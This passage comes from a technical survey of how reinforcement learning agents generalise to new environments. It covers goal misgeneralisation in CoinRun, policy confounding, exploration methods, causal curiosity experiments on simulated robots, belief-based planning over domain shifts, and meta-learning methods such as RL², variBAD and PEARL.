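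More recent work applies the epistemic POMDP to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset before the test. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats the identity of the true environment as hidden and uses learned models to plan during the test episode. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* also starts from the epistemic POMDP and aims for a policy that adapts as it acts.

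Better handling of uncertainty has a limit. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even with unlimited data and computation, an agent would learn only its training task. An agent that has mastered long division may have learned nothing useful for navigation, whichever algorithm was used to train it.

### Factors that vary together

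Many training levels can still leave the right behaviour undetermined if two factors always change together. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the platform game CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin somewhere else.

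The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 test levels, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13%. A crude script that always moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The agent's success rate alone would not have shown how little the coin affected its behaviour.

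Three rules fit the training levels equally well: reach the coin, reach the end wall, or keep moving right. To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A single training run had thus produced one rule for choosing actions (keep moving right) and another for estimating values (reach the wall), rather than the intended rule of reaching the coin.

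When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, breaking its link with the wall, agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The amount of randomisation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was always near the top right corner, agents kept relying on its usual location until the region it could appear in was quite large.

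### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains when a few exceptions can fail to correct the agent. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the coin is away from the wall in 1% of training levels, a policy that always runs to the wall has an average return at most 0.01 below the optimum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore stop at this policy. In a test where every coin is away from the wall, it could lose almost all of the achievable return.

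The theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal, but it doesn't imply that training will find it, so the theorem is compatible with the large improvement Langosco and colleagues saw at 2%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax expected regret instead. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent learns to minimise this shortfall, called regret. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can keep choosing levels where this lowers its return, even if they were originally rare. Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret loses at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of the available levels.

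This guarantee applies to an agent that can observe which level it is in. If part of the level is hidden, the bound must also include regret that no single policy can avoid. The method also needs training levels that separate the coin from the wall, and the reward in those levels must be reliable. In grid-world experiments, ordinary domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find a minimax policy.

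Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Using ACE, their company's proprietary method, they collected images from 50 test levels without reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent trained on the average of the two collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels. This rose to 71.70% after a person indicated the correct candidate. Averaging over possible reward rules resembles the epistemic POMDP approach, but this agent continued to train on test levels, so this is not zero-shot transfer.

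### Correlations that the policy creates

The designer of CoinRun created a misleading correlation by putting the coin next to the wall. An agent can also create one through its own behaviour, which *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls policy confounding. In the paper's small example maze, a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals gives a reward of +1; the other gives −1. The agent sees the signal only once, so it seems to need memory.

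A trained agent learns to take the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. Its location then shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. Suau and colleagues tested the agents with a patch of ice that pushed them from one route to the other, and PPO agents could no longer choose the right goal.

The definition compares observing with intervening. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the history that the agent retains. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

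$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the predicted next state. Under the trained policy, an agent at the green goal always earns 1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, it may earn 1 or lose 1.

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience faces no hidden confounding. Their argument relies on the agent having access to whatever prompted its actions. Here the agent had access to the signal, but the confounding returned because the agent stopped using it.

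The ice forces the agent into states that were already possible in the original maze, but the agent still fails. The agent can also fail when it observes the full state. In another test maze, the observation always showed the agent's row, but PPO learned to ignore it because its usual path stayed in the top row. PPO then failed when a detour took it through the bottom row.

DQN did well in all three of Suau and colleagues' mazes because it trains on stored experience from many earlier policies. In the signal maze, its test return held up with 100,000 stored steps but fell with 10,000, because a small store soon contains only the agent's latest behaviour. Continued random exploration restored good performance with the small store. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones worked in the signal maze, but random noise was not enough in a maze where the agent had to remember whether it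 had picked up a key.

The mazes are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues do not measure how common the problem is in realistic tasks. Their remedies all broaden the agent's experience. *Breaking Habits* (2025) instead examines the role of the advantage function in learning representations based on causes. This function measures how much better an action is than the policy's average.

### Exploring more widely during training

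If narrow experience creates misleading correlations, an agent might benefit from practising in situations that its best policy would never visit. The benefit depends on which states appear in the test. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it during training. In a grid of four rooms, a new starting position is reachable if the doorways and the goal match a training level, but a new arrangement of doorways is unreachable because no action moves a doorway.

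A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is optimal in every test that starts in one, since the agent can never leave the reachable set. This is the argument for exploring when tests are reachable, but it gives no guarantee for unreachable tests.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained a DQN agent from 40 starting states for 500,000 steps, stored every step and varied how long the agent kept exploring. Longer exploration barely changed the training return but improved the test return, even for doorway arrangements the agent could not reach during training.

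*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains the unreachable case with another small example. An agent has to reach the centre of a cross from one of its four ends, and the background colour depends on where it starts. Along the best routes, colour perfectly predicts the right direction. If the agent also wanders to the other ends, it sees every colour paired with every direction, so colour no longer predicts which way to go. PPO solved the four training tasks but did not reliably transfer to a new colour, whereas an agent that explored first did much better.

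Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then treats the state it has reached as a new starting state and trains only on what follows. On Procgen, test performance showed no significant difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games, and seemed better in three and slightly worse in two. The exploring policy may have been too weak to find usefully different states.

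More exploration can also make generalisation worse. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) compared Explore-Go with an agent that kept exploring throughout each episode, using 200 four-room training levels and 200 unreachable test levels. The constant explorer covered more states and actions but generalised worse, and its value estimates were less accurate. An agent that visits a state and then leaves to keep exploring never learns how well it could have done from there. Explore-Go avoids this because the agent tries to solve the task from each place it reaches.

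Explore-Go also helped in a partially observable ViZDoom task, where the agent sees a labyrinth in first person and must find a green vest. Weltevrede and colleagues used a recurrent version of PPO and cleared its memory after the exploratory steps. Over 20 seeds, Explore-Go matched the baseline in training and did significantly better in unreachable tests. Most of their experiments, including this one, involve reaching a particular place, so it is less clear how much the method helps with other kinds of task.

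Exploration can break a correlation only if the agent can reach a state where the correlation doesn't hold. In the signal maze, the agent can walk to the lower route after a green signal and see what happens. In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin is always at the wall, so someone has to change the levels before the agent can find a coin anywhere else, however thoroughly it explores.

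## Finding the hidden factor by experiment

Exploring widely gives an agent varied experience, but some actions reveal far more about a hidden factor than others. Lifting a block, for example, reveals its mass more directly than pushing it. Along with their definition of a causal factor, Sontakke and colleagues published causal curiosity, a training method designed to find informative actions without any task reward.

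### Rewarding a clean split

The agent tries a sequence of actions, six control steps long, in every training domain. It then sorts the resulting observation sequences into two clusters, $C_1$ and $C_2$. The reward is the gap between the clusters minus the width of each:

$$\min_{o \in C_1,\, o' \in C_2} d(o, o') \;-\; \max_{o,\, o'' \in C_1} d(o, o'') \;-\; \max_{o',\, o''' \in C_2} d(o', o''')$$

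Take four blocks that combine a mass of 1 or 4 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.25 or 1. Let the outcome be each block's acceleration in m/s², and let the distance $d$ be the difference between two accelerations. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the rewards for three possible actions are:

| Action | 1 kg, friction 0.25 | 1 kg, friction 1 | 4 kg, friction 0.25 | 4 kg, friction 1 | Reward for the best split |
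|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull up with 20 N | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Push with 20 N | 17.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Push with 9 N | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |

The pull produces two tight clusters, one for each mass. The 20-newton push produces four different accelerations, and however they are grouped, the gap between the clusters is no larger than their combined width.

The agent uses the cross-entropy method to find a good sequence. It draws 30 random sequences, tries each in all the training domains, shifts its sampling towards the best 10%, and repeats the process ten times.

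The reason for preferring two tight clusters comes from information theory. If several independent causes affect an outcome, each adds information to it, so the outcome takes longer to describe. Sontakke and colleagues therefore look for the actions that minimise

$$L(M) + L(O \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of a description of the model and $L(O \mid M)$ is the length of what remains to be said about the outcomes once the model is known. They fix the model to two clusters, so only the second term can change. After the pull, one bit per block describes everything that happened. After the 20-newton push, the agent would also have to record how far each block strayed from its cluster.

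However, outcomes can have a short description even when they depend on more than one factor. The 9-newton push moves only the block that is both light and smooth, so its outcome depends on both mass and friction, yet the two clusters are perfectly tight. The pull still gets a higher reward here, but if the robot could exert no more than 12 newtons, its best pull would get a reward of only 2, and the search would choose a push that mixes the two factors.

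### One factor after another

After the first experiment, the agent divides the training domains into two groups, such as heavy and light blocks. It then searches for a new experiment within each group. Blocks in the same group have similar masses, so the next clean split should come from another factor, such as size. The agent repeats this until it has made one level of splits for each factor.

With three factors, training produces $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ experiments and eight groups of domains. In a new domain, the agent needs only three of the experiments. It performs the first, resets the environment, and uses the result to choose the next. The three results form a binary code, which might mean "heavy, small, round". A policy receives this code along with its usual observations.

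Each group gets its own experiment, so the second bit could represent different factors in different groups, such as size among heavy blocks and shape among light ones. In practice, however, Sontakke and colleagues found that each level of their tree corresponded to a single factor.

The number of experiments roughly doubles with every extra factor, so ten factors would require 1,023. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth but argue that a human scientist who studies one factor at a time would face it too.

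### What the robots learned to do

The main experiments used CausalWorld, a robotic manipulation benchmark in which a simulated three-fingered robot handled one block at a time. In the simplest set-up, five blocks differed only in mass, from 0.1 to 0.5 kg. Another set-up had 30 blocks that also varied in size, from 5 to 10 cm, and the largest had 60 that varied in mass, size and shape.

In experiments by Sontakke and colleagues, the robot learned to tell heavy blocks from light ones by grasping and lifting them. It learned to distinguish spheres from cubes with a gentle push that made the spheres roll. It learned to test mass by lifting when it could observe only the block's height, and by pushing when it could observe only one horizontal coordinate.

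They also trained four simulated walking robots, each with body masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. The half-cheetah learned to do a front flip, the hopper to hop, and the ant to rear up on its hind legs. All of these movements are sensitive to body mass, and no task reward specified them.

The experiments also helped the robots learn ordinary tasks. Agents using causal curiosity learned behaviours such as lifting in about 2.5 times fewer training steps than a standard planner needed to learn similar ones from a task reward. With further training on a task reward, the agents then adapted these behaviours to lift a block to a set height or send it in a set direction.

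Training on both rewards at once worked less well because they conflict. The causal curiosity reward is highest when the robot lifts some blocks and fails to lift others, whereas the task reward favours lifting all of them.

### Transfer to heavier blocks

Sontakke and colleagues tested whether the code helps by training a PPO policy to move a block to a target position and orientation. The block's mass ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 kg across the ten training domains and was 0.7 or 0.75 kg in the two test domains. In a second version, the block's size also varied. They chose heavy test blocks because large, light ones sometimes reached the goal by accident.

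Over 10 random seeds, the policy with the code did significantly better than two policies that had the same architecture but no code, one trained on the same ten domains and the other only on the test domains. Its advantage over the policy trained on the same ten domains was larger when both mass and size varied.

The paper calls this zero-shot transfer, but under Kirk and colleagues' stricter definition it is few-shot adaptation, because the agent experiments on the test block and resets the environment before the scored episode.

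The test also required little precision from the code. When only mass varied, the code was a single bit. Both test blocks were heavier than any in training, so a correct experiment should label both "heavy". The bit leads the policy to act as it did with the heavier training blocks but cannot distinguish 0.7 kg from 0.75 kg.

These results are good evidence that a rough label helps. They are weaker evidence for isolating one factor at a time, because the comparison had no recurrent agent, which could have inferred the mass while doing the task, and no agent that was given the true mass.

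### How precisely an experiment can measure a factor

Arana-Catania and Guo (2025), in *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity*, tested the method's accuracy on a cube in the same simulator. They varied five factors:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass | 0.01 to 0.5 kg |
| Size | 0.05 to 0.1 m |
| Lateral friction, which resists sliding | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Spinning friction, which resists turning on the spot | 0.001 to 1.0 |
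| Gravity | 1.0 to 11.5 m/s² |

Each test used 20 domains, half from a low range of the factor and half from a high range. The robot had to find a sequence of six movements that separated them. The reward was

$$R = F_1 + 0.1\,S$$

where $S$ measures how tight and well separated the clusters are. The $F_1$ score measures how well the clusters match the true groups, and equals 1 when every cube is in the right one. Computing it requires the true labels, so this version of the method is supervised. The original agent had no labels and could do worse.

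When only one factor varied and the two ranges were far apart, the robot separated the groups perfectly for all five factors. Arana-Catania and Guo then split each range six more times. At the finest level, the robot could still distinguish cubes of 10.0 to 10.2 grams from cubes of 10.4 to 10.7 grams. It also scored perfectly at the other end of the mass range, and at both ends of the other factors' ranges.

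To keep the groups apart, each split leaves out the middle third of the range it divides. After seven splits, the groups cover only about 6% of the original range of masses, and a cube whose mass falls in a gap belongs to no group. The measurements also used positions from a simulator. On a real robot, sensor noise could easily hide a difference of a fraction of a gram.

A further test shrank the gap between the two original ranges to about 4% of their width. The robot still separated most factors perfectly, but the clusters became about 25% less distinct. The $F_1$ score fell to 0.90 for mass with one search method and to 0.95 for spinning friction with the other.

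### When two factors vary at once

The method was much less reliable when a second factor varied independently of the one the robot was trying to identify. The table gives $F_1$ scores first for the original cross-entropy search, then for a search using PPO. Random grouping would score about 0.5.

| Factor to identify | Mass also varies | Size also varies | Lateral friction also varies | Spinning friction also varies | Gravity also varies |
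|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | – | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | not tested |
| Size | 1.00 / 1.00 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Lateral friction | 0.85 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.60 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Spinning friction | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 1.00 | – | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Gravity | not tested | 0.90 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | – |

Size was easy to identify whatever else changed, perhaps because it determines where the robot's fingers meet the cube. Spinning friction was the hardest to identify, but it never interfered with identifying another factor. Both results would make sense if spinning friction has little effect on the cube's movement.

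Arana-Catania and Guo left out the combination of mass and gravity because the effects of the two factors partly counteract each other. An agent would find it hard to separate such a pair.

The failures are striking because the search had the true labels to guide it. However, Arana-Catania and Guo did not tune the search for each test, so some of the failures might disappear with more tuning.

They also tested causally related factors, with gravity influencing one or both kinds of friction. The scores were nearly perfect, but this does not show that the robot isolated gravity. If friction tends to be high whenever gravity is strong, an experiment that responds to friction can help sort the domains by gravity.

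### Choosing movements that separate the factors

Engineers have another way to handle several unknown factors, called system identification. They record how a real robot moves, then adjust the parameters of a simulator until it reproduces the recording. The choice of movements matters here too, as a simple model from Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, shows:

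$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta u_t - \phi v_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is an object's position, $u$ is the applied force and $v$ is the velocity. The unknown $\theta$ determines how strongly the object responds to force, and $\phi$ is the damping that slows it down. If the estimate of $\phi$ is wrong, the average error in the estimate of $\theta$ is

$$(\hat\phi - \phi)\,\frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}$$

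Suppose the robot always applies a force of 1 while the object moves at a speed of 1. An error of 0.1 in the damping then produces an error of 0.1 in $\theta$, and the two errors cancel, so the simulator still matches the recording. If the robot instead alternates between pushing the object from rest and letting it coast, $u_t v_t$ is always zero and the damping error no longer affects $\theta$.

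Shin and colleagues extend this idea to many parameters. They divide a movement into segments and calculate, for each segment, how much of each parameter's effect could not be reproduced by changing the others. They then score each parameter by the segment where this amount is largest, so different parts of the movement can reveal different parameters. In simulations that included a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a quadcopter, this reduced the average identification error by 39.6% compared with the best earlier method of active exploration.

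Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, applied an earlier approach to real robots. They first estimated a robot's parameters from ordinary movements, then searched for commands that would make its motion more informative about those parameters. With the improved estimates, they trained new policies in simulation and transferred them to the robot. These policies outperformed the baselines by 42% to 63% on movement tasks, including some in which a four-legged robot carried a load of about a third of its weight.

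These methods estimate numerical values instead of sorting a factor into "high" or "low". But they require a simulator that already contains the right parameters, whereas causal curiosity can find a difference that nobody has named. An agent may also need to discover which variables affect each other. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) rewards the agent for intervening in states where it is uncertain about these links.

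### Noticing a factor that never varied

An agent can also use experiments to check whether its training has prepared it for a new domain. In *GalilAI*, Sontakke and colleagues distinguish the factors that varied in training from those that stayed constant. They call a domain out-of-task if any constant factor has changed. A domain with a block heavier than any in training is still in-task if mass varied, but a domain with a broken motor is out-of-task if every training robot had a working one.

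GalilAI tests a new domain as follows:

1. The agent infers the familiar factors as usual. If it fails to lift a block, for example, it may conclude that the block is heavy.
2. It collects the training domains that it represents in a similar way, here those with heavy blocks.
3. It uses causal curiosity to search for an experiment that splits this collection, together with the new domain, into two clusters.
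4. If the new domain ends up in a cluster of its own, the agent concludes that it is out-of-task.

If the block really is heavy, it should behave much like the other heavy blocks in every experiment. If the motor is broken, some movement should reveal a difference that the block's mass cannot explain. The agent could then hand control to a person.

In CausalWorld, Sontakke and colleagues trained the agent on blocks of different masses or sizes, then changed another factor. Over 10 seeds per setting, the agent raised no false alarms. It always detected a change in how often the robot received sensor readings, but detected changes in joint damping or block mass only when they were fairly large.

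The simulated walking robots showed a similar pattern. Wind was relatively easy to detect, even when body mass also varied. With friction as the familiar factor, the cheetah and hopper often missed a change in body mass to 0.8 or 1.2 times normal. Gravity was the hardest to detect, especially near its usual value. For comparison, Sontakke and colleagues trained networks to predict each domain's dynamics and looked for disagreement between them, but this approach had low detection accuracy or many false alarms.

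The robots' experiments often made physical sense. According to Sontakke and colleagues, the robots detected a change in gravity by falling, which works because objects of different masses fall with the same acceleration. They detected wind by using their bodies as sails. They tested their own mass by doing handstands, which involved little horizontal movement, so friction had less effect on the result.

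A fall is harmless in a simulator but could damage a real robot, particularly one with a broken motor. Sobanbabu and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a policy trained directly to explore might move erratically. They avoided it by choosing only the commands for a walking policy that was already trained.

### Planning with a belief over domains

Causal curiosity rewards an informative experiment whether or not the information is useful. A planner can instead weigh an experiment's benefit against the reward lost by running it. In the tiger problem, for example, the best policy listens only until the hints for one side outnumber those for the other by two.

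Ceriscioli and Mohan provide a framework for such decisions when the domain is unknown. They represent a change in a variable's mechanism as a matrix, which they call a stochastic shift. Entry $p_{ij}$ gives the probability that the shift turns value $i$ into value $j$:

$$P(X = x_j \mid \text{causes};\, \sigma) = \sum_i p_{ij}\, P(X = x_i \mid \text{causes})$$

For example, suppose a push moves a block 80% of the time on a smooth floor, and a rough floor stops half of those movements. With the values in the order "moves", "stays", the matrix is

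$$A_\sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the chance of movement falls to $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If the planner knows which shift has occurred, it can substitute the new probabilities and solve an ordinary POMDP. If it does not, it needs a joint belief $b(s, \sigma)$ over the state and the shift. After action $a$ and observation $o'$, the new belief is

$$b'(s', \sigma) = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a; \sigma)\, b(s, \sigma)}{\Pr(o' \mid a, b)}$$

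This is the usual belief update, with a separate transition function for each domain.

Suppose the block starts at its near position, and a successful push moves it to a far one. The robot initially considers the two floors equally likely, and its camera reports the block's position correctly 90% of the time. The robot pushes once, and the camera reports "near":

| Position and floor | Predicted probability after the push | Chance that the camera reports "near" | Product | New belief |
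|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, smooth | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Far, smooth | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Near, rough | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Far, rough | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.42, and dividing by this total gives the robot's new belief that the floor is rough with probability 0.69. Its beliefs about the floor and the block's position are now linked. If the block is near, the probability of a rough floor is 0.75, but if the camera was wrong and the block is far, it is only 0.33. Storing the two beliefs separately would lose this link.

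### Different shifts, same data

An agent can't always work out which shift has occurred. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that lands heads 75% of the time after someone alters it. With the values in the order "heads", "tails", both of these matrices explain the change:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

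The left matrix keeps every head and turns half of the tails into heads, and the right matrix turns half of the heads into tails and all of the tails into heads. No number of further tosses of this coin can distinguish the two matrices.

The ambiguity does not matter if the agent only has to bet on this coin, but it may matter elsewhere. If a coin originally landed heads 90% of the time, the left-hand shift would raise that to 95% and the right-hand shift would lower it to 55%. To find out which shift has occurred, the agent would need an experiment that changes the original probabilities.

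### What the planning theorem leaves out

Ceriscioli and Mohan's proof that the value function stays piecewise linear and convex depends on a probability cancelling out. The belief update divides by the probability of the observation, which could make the value non-linear, but the expected value multiplies each possible outcome by that same probability.

The planning problem is still large even with this shape. With 100 states and 25 possible domains, the joint belief has 2,500 entries instead of 100. The number of plans can also grow very quickly. With three actions and two observations, there are three one-step plans, 27 two-step plans and 2,187 three-step plans. Planners can discard many of these, but the rest take more computation because the belief is larger.

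The theorem also assumes that the planner has the correct causal model, including every transition and observation probability, as well as a set of possible shifts and a prior over them. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that a stochastic shift can turn any distribution over a finite set of values into any other. But this result does not determine which shifts the planner should consider, and the paper has no experiments that test how to choose them.

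If a robot's set of shifts contains only different floors, it would have to attribute a broken motor to whichever floor best fitted its observations. GalilAI's test can detect some such faults because it doesn't need a list of them, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do next.

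## Learning to adapt across very many environments

Another approach is to train the agent on a great many domains, reward it only for the task, and let its memory last long enough for an early experiment to increase its later reward. This requires neither the list of possible changes needed for planning with a belief over domains nor the special reward for informative experiments needed for causal curiosity.

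### Experiments that nobody asked for

Duan and colleagues published the best-known version in 2016 and called it RL², because a slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network that then learns quickly by itself. Each training trial runs several episodes in one randomly drawn domain. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the end of an episode resets the environment but not the network's internal state, and that training maximises the return over the whole trial. The network also receives its last action and reward. Its weights stay fixed after training, so any improvement within a trial has to come from the internal state.

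Suppose a robot gets ten attempts at sliding a block onto a target, with one shove per attempt. The block weighs 1 or 4 kg with equal probability, and the robot can't see which. The right shove earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of −4. A light tap uses up an attempt and earns no reward, but the block's movement reveals its weight.

| Policy | Expected return over ten attempts |
|---|---|
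| Shove every time, without memory | −15 |
| Never shove | 0 |
| Guess first, then use the result | 7.5 |
| Tap first, then shove correctly | 9 |

The reward has no term for weighing blocks. Training makes the tap more likely because nine successes follow it and all of them count towards its return. If the return stopped at the end of each attempt, the tap would get no credit.

Zhu writes the objective as an average over environments $e$, with a policy that may depend on the history $h_t$. For a single task it reads

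$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Learning to adapt across many environments amounts to solving the folded POMDP with the training distribution as the prior over domains. The best policy behaves as if it updated a belief over domains by Bayes' rule, even if no part of the network computes one explicitly.

When an agent trains on only a few domains, the easiest way to earn the reward is to recognise each one and recall what worked there. Zisselman and colleagues' recurrent agent apparently did this in its 128 training mazes. Experimenting becomes the better strategy only when there are too many domains to memorise.

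### What the memory learns to predict

RL² trains its memory only to help the network choose actions and estimate returns. Two later methods instead train an explicit estimate of the hidden factor, a short vector called $m$ here.

In variBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2020, a recurrent encoder reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of $m$. During training, a second network, the decoder, uses $m$ to predict the states and rewards of the whole trajectory $\tau_{:H}$, including steps the encoder has not yet seen. Training maximises

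$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H} \mid m)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises large changes to the estimate between steps, so a new observation should change the estimate only as much as the improved predictions justify. The policy receives the state together with the mean and variance, so it can distinguish a confident estimate from an uncertain one. The decoder is not needed after training.

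PEARL, published by Rakelly and colleagues in 2019, treats the history as an unordered set of transitions. It makes a Gaussian estimate of $m$ from each transition and multiplies these estimates together. If the estimates from two pushes have means of 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the combined estimate has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5. The encoder learns from the errors of the network that predicts each action's value, so $m$ has to capture whatever affects the return.

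| Method | What trains the memory | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Task reward alone | The network's internal state |
| variBAD | Predicting past and future states and rewards | Mean and variance of $m$ |
| PEARL | Predicting the value of actions | One random draw of $m$ |

These targets preserve different information. In a family of environments where only the product of mass and friction affects the return, PEARL's target does not reward separating the two, but variBAD's does, because a heavy, smooth block and a light, rough one accelerate differently when pushed hard. However, variBAD's target also rewards encoding predictable but useless details, such as the brightness of a background lamp.

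Drawing a single value of $m$ also has a drawback. PEARL acts as if that value were correct, gathers data and then draws again. In its ideal form, it chooses among policies that are each best for one candidate value, and none of those policies would tap the block. The agent can still learn about $m$ from its mistakes, but it doesn't plan experiments to find it.

### How far an ordinary recurrent network gets

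In Packer and colleagues' tests, RL² performed much worse than agents without memory. Such results encouraged the view that general-purpose recurrent agents are too hard to train and that each kind of POMDP needs its own method. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov challenged this view in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2022). They compared one recurrent design with six specialised methods on 21 environments, including robots with hidden physical factors and tasks that change from trial to trial. The recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher final returns on 18 of them.

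Ni and colleagues made ordinary design choices. They gave the policy and value networks separate recurrent encoders, because large value updates disrupted the policy when the two shared one. The algorithms learned from stored experience, so they could use each step many times. Ni and colleagues also tuned how much history the networks saw in training and whether they received past actions and rewards.

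The result weakens the case that an agent needs an explicit belief or a special objective to infer a hidden factor. Careful tuning might also improve the specialised methods, so the result doesn't show that they are useless. It means that a new method should have to beat a well-tuned recurrent agent, a comparison that the tests of causal curiosity did not include.

### Taking the memory away

Domain randomisation uses the same average over domains. A policy without memory has to act the same way in all domains that look alike, and Biedenkapp notes that the resulting policy often works well on average but is suboptimal in individual domains. The loss can range from zero to nearly all of the achievable return.

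The sliding block shows why. Assume that the friction coefficient is 0.2, the target is 1 m away, and the block's starting position varies so that it reveals nothing about the block's mass. A block that leaves the robot's hand at speed $v$ slides $v^2/(2\mu g)$, or about $v^2/4$ here.

| Shove | 1 kg block slides | 4 kg block slides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 N·s | 1.00 m | 0.06 m |
| 5 N·s | 6.25 m | 0.39 m |
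| 8 N·s | 16.00 m | 1.00 m |

The shove that suits the average mass, 5 N·s, fails with both blocks. The best a memoryless robot can do is choose 2 or 8 and succeed half the time. But if someone places a padded stop at the target, a shove of 8 N·s works for both blocks. The difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\max_\pi J_h(\pi)\big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_h\big[J_h(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_h(\pi)$ is the expected return in domain $h$ and $\pi$ ranges over memoryless policies. It is the return lost by not knowing the domain. With success worth 1 and failure 0, it equals 0.5 without the stop and 0 with it, although the range of masses is the same.

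Whether randomisation is safe therefore depends on whether a single policy is nearly best in every domain, not on the range of the factor. Peng and colleagues' memoryless policy came close to this by pushing a puck slowly, whereas Benad and colleagues' reversed motors make such a policy impossible by design. Optimising for the worst domain does not help because, as Biedenkapp points out, the policy then becomes very conservative and its average performance falls further.

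### Worlds by the million

DeepMind trained agents on a far larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D environment whose terrain, objects, goals and other players changed from task to task. Each agent in the final generation experienced about 3.4 million tasks in 4,000 worlds. The agents earned at least some reward on nearly all held-out tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But each agent received a description of its goal, and the physics never changed, so it had few hidden factors to infer. The training tasks also adapted to the agents' progress, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of how they were selected.

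In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind added rules that transform objects when they touch, and hid some of these rules from the successor agent, AdA. AdA therefore had more to discover than its predecessor, because the transition function varied along with the layout and the goal. It used the trial structure of RL² and, as its memory, a transformer, a network that can use information from many past steps. In unseen tasks, AdA tested combinations of objects and improved over a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people did. Performance rose with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the size of the task pool, which contained billions of tasks in the largest runs.

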